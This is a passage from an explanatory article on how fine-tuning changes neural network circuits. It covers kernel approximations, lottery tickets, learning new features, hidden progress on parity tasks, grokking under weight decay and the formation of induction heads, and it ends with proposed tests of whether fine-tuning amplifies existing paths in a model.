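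In this theory, the degree of reuse depends on the relative sizes of the weights in different layers as well as on what pretraining taught the network. The main theorem describes networks whose output layer the researchers reset, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) instead studies fine-tuning that starts with all of the pretrained network's predictions intact, and again the difference between the squares of the two weights strongly affects the result.

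### The kernel view of fine-tuning

A different theory treats fine-tuning as a change so small that the model behaves almost like a straight line around its starting weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define this kernel behaviour by two conditions. First, the change in the output is close to the change in the weights multiplied by the gradient. Second, that gradient stays about the same throughout training. The outcome then depends only on how similar the gradients for different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are before training:

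$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; \theta_0)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $\theta_0$ are its starting weights. The features in this theory are the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight on each input. Training changes how much each feature counts but doesn't change the features themselves.

In the toy model, the kernel view amounts to keeping every path's growth factor at its initial value. With two equal weights per path, the final strengths are still 0.91 and 0.09. With three, they are 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1, compared with 42 to 1 when the growth factors can change. The kernel view includes the strong path's initial advantage but leaves out the further advantage that path gains by growing.

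Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with only 16 or 64 examples per answer, and phrased each task as a missing word, for example by adding "It was ___" after a film review. Predictions from the kernel alone came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also met the two conditions fairly consistently.

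| Task (64 examples per answer) | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Whether a text follows, contradicts or neither (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| What kind of answer a question asks for | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers set loose conditions, counting the first as met if the straight-line approximation reproduced at least half of the gain from fine-tuning. They suspect that badly worded prompts caused the failures. Their theorem also assumes that as pretrained models get wider, they come to solve the task perfectly without fine-tuning. It therefore applies to tasks that the model can already nearly solve, but on RTE, where the pretrained model was close to guessing, the kernel still did almost as well as fine-tuning.

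Wentworth (2021), in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, used the same approximation to reinterpret lottery tickets. He doubts that a random network contains a circuit that already recognises dogs. Instead, he describes the tickets as all the functions that the network can reach by a straight-line change in its weights:

$$F(x) = f(x, \theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(x, \theta_0)$$

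Training sets the weight change $\Delta\theta$, which determines which of these functions results. The starting weights determine the whole set of possible functions, so it is reasonable to call this selection.

However, an option in this set doesn't have to be a working circuit. For example, the path with weights 0 and 1 outputs zero for every input, but it counts as an available feature because the gradient for its zero weight is nonzero. Kernel behaviour would therefore show that the starting model was sensitive in the right ways, but not that it had a circuit for the task.

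This approximation also can't describe features that change during training. According to a comment on Wentworth's post, each neuron keeps computing the same function under the approximation. Explaining a new feature requires a theory in which neurons can change.

### Fine-tuning that learns a new feature

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives such a theory for a network with one hidden layer. The pretrained network has learned $m$ features, each represented by one neuron, and the new task needs all of these plus one more. A spare neuron starts with a very small weight vector that points in a random direction.

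They assume that the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden layer. A neuron then turns towards a new direction at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its vector's length. Other things being equal, a vector a hundredth as long turns 10,000 times as fast, so the spare neuron turns towards the missing feature before the old neurons have moved noticeably. Unlike the weakest path in the toy model, which changes least, the smallest neuron changes most here because the relevant change is in its direction.

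The network needs a number of examples proportional to the size of its input, regardless of how many features it already has. The same number isn't enough when training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning therefore builds a new feature in this model, and it needs less data because the old features are in place. For part of the training, the output weights of the old features compensate for the missing feature, and they return to their correct values only at the end. A comparison with an early checkpoint could so suggest that the network was solving the new task by adjusting old features.

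The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular, that only one is new, and that the network has a spare neuron. It shows that gradient descent can learn a new feature without damaging old ones, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Gradual growth without visible progress

Gradient descent could also find a circuit by changing the weights more or less at random until something works. That would be an ordinary search, like experiments that add noise to copies of a model and keep the best ones.

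Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, looked for such a search in a task that seems to require one. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to find out which $k$. With 50 positions and three that matter, there are 19,600 possibilities. A guess that gets two of the three right predicts the answer no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't reveal partial progress.

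Small networks of many kinds learned the task anyway. Their accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, which looks like a lucky find. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think otherwise:

- A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million runs none did.
- The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network happened to see.
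- A wider network tries more things at once, so a search should keep getting faster as width increases. Instead, the gain levelled off.

From the start of training, the gradient weakly indicates which inputs matter. For example, suppose a single neuron has five inputs, two of which determine the answer, and all its weights equal 1. With the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this example, the average gradient is 3/16 in size for the two relevant weights and 1/16, with the opposite sign, for the other three. A training step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others, even though the neuron's predictions are still useless. In larger networks, the researchers detected this progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

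They also analysed a network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums. Each sum covers a separate group of inputs with one relevant position. The average gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so the network is a single path with $k$ weights. When $k$ is 3 or more, the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49% (guessing gives 50%), and then improves quickly.

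Gradual growth can still take many steps. The number of steps rose roughly in line with the number of possible sets of $k$ positions, as it would for a search through all of them. But the network improves all the relevant weights together from the start, rather than testing one candidate circuit after another.

The task is also a clear case where the kernel view fails. Barak and colleagues prove that no moderately sized set of fixed features can represent every version of the task with weights of reasonable size. Their narrow networks could learn the task only by changing their features.

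### When a better circuit arrives late

An early advantage may not last. When Barak and colleagues trained the network on a limited set of examples, it first memorised them and began to do well on new examples much later, a delay researchers call grokking. The training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights a little.

The toy model suggests how weight decay could let one circuit replace another. Suppose an old path and a new one each have two equal weights, but the new path adds $g$ times as much to the output for the same strength. If $\rho$ is the rate at which decay shrinks the weights, then

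$$\frac{ds_{\text{old}}}{dt} = 2s_{\text{old}}\,(1 - S - \rho) \qquad \frac{ds_{\text{new}}}{dt} = 2s_{\text{new}}\,\big(g(1 - S) - \rho\big)$$

The old path stops growing when the remaining error $1-S$ has fallen to $\rho$. If $g$ is greater than 1, the new path is still growing at that point and slowly replaces the old one. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $g = 1.5$, the new path takes about 500 units of time to make up a hundredfold disadvantage, while the old path takes only about two units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If the old path had memorised the training examples and the new one followed a general rule, accuracy on new examples would improve only during this slow replacement.

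This explanation is possible, but the parity experiments didn't test it. If it applies to fine-tuning, a short run could only strengthen an old circuit, while a much longer run on the same data could replace it.

### Circuits that need several parts at once

Induction heads are a more realistic case because they are transformer circuits with several parts. An earlier head has to mark each token with the one before it. The induction head uses these marks to find where the current token appeared before, and copies the token that followed.

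In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two characters with random labels and then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. The model first learned to choose between the two labels at random. After a long plateau, it quickly became almost perfect.

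To find out why, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed some of the model's internal signals at their ideal values from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. Unlike comparing checkpoints, this shows how one part affects the learning of another. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: marking each token with the previous one, matching the current token to those marks, and copying the label.

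The sudden improvement took about 200,000 steps in normal training, about 75,000 with the marking supplied, and about 50,000 with the copying supplied. When only the copying was left to learn, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. A product of three quantities behaves the same way. If all three start small, each slows the others' growth, but if two are already large, the third improves from the first step.

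If pretraining has supplied all but one part of a circuit, fine-tuning could similarly add the missing part quickly. A rapid gain in performance is therefore weak evidence that the base model already had the whole circuit.

Singh and colleagues also looked for competition between heads. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and each could learn the task when it was the only one active. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest when all eight trained together, which suggests that the heads compete. But individual speed didn't predict how the other heads ranked. One of the slowest alone became the second strongest in the full model, perhaps because the strongest head helped it. The heads also added to each other's effect, so the strongest head didn't prevent the others from contributing.

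Like the parity networks, these small transformers started from random weights. A pretrained model starts with many working parts, which should make plateaus shorter and new connections easier to form.

### What amplification would look like in fine-tuning

Researchers could use the theory to test whether fine-tuning amplifies existing paths in a real model. If it does, and the weights along those paths are evenly spread, the strongest useful edges should gain the most, and each should grow at least in proportion to its current effect. If fine-tuning instead builds new connections, some edges that start with almost no effect should strengthen quickly.

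The evidence is mixed. The long training runs on the name puzzle in GPT-2 fit amplification. The results from Rojas Nunez and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues fit it less well, because the changes weren't concentrated in the strongest parts. But both groups measured strength indirectly. A better test would be to patch the same edges at closely spaced checkpoints and plot each edge's rate of growth against its current effect. An edge whose effect grows steadily from zero would count against amplification, even if the old circuit also got stronger.
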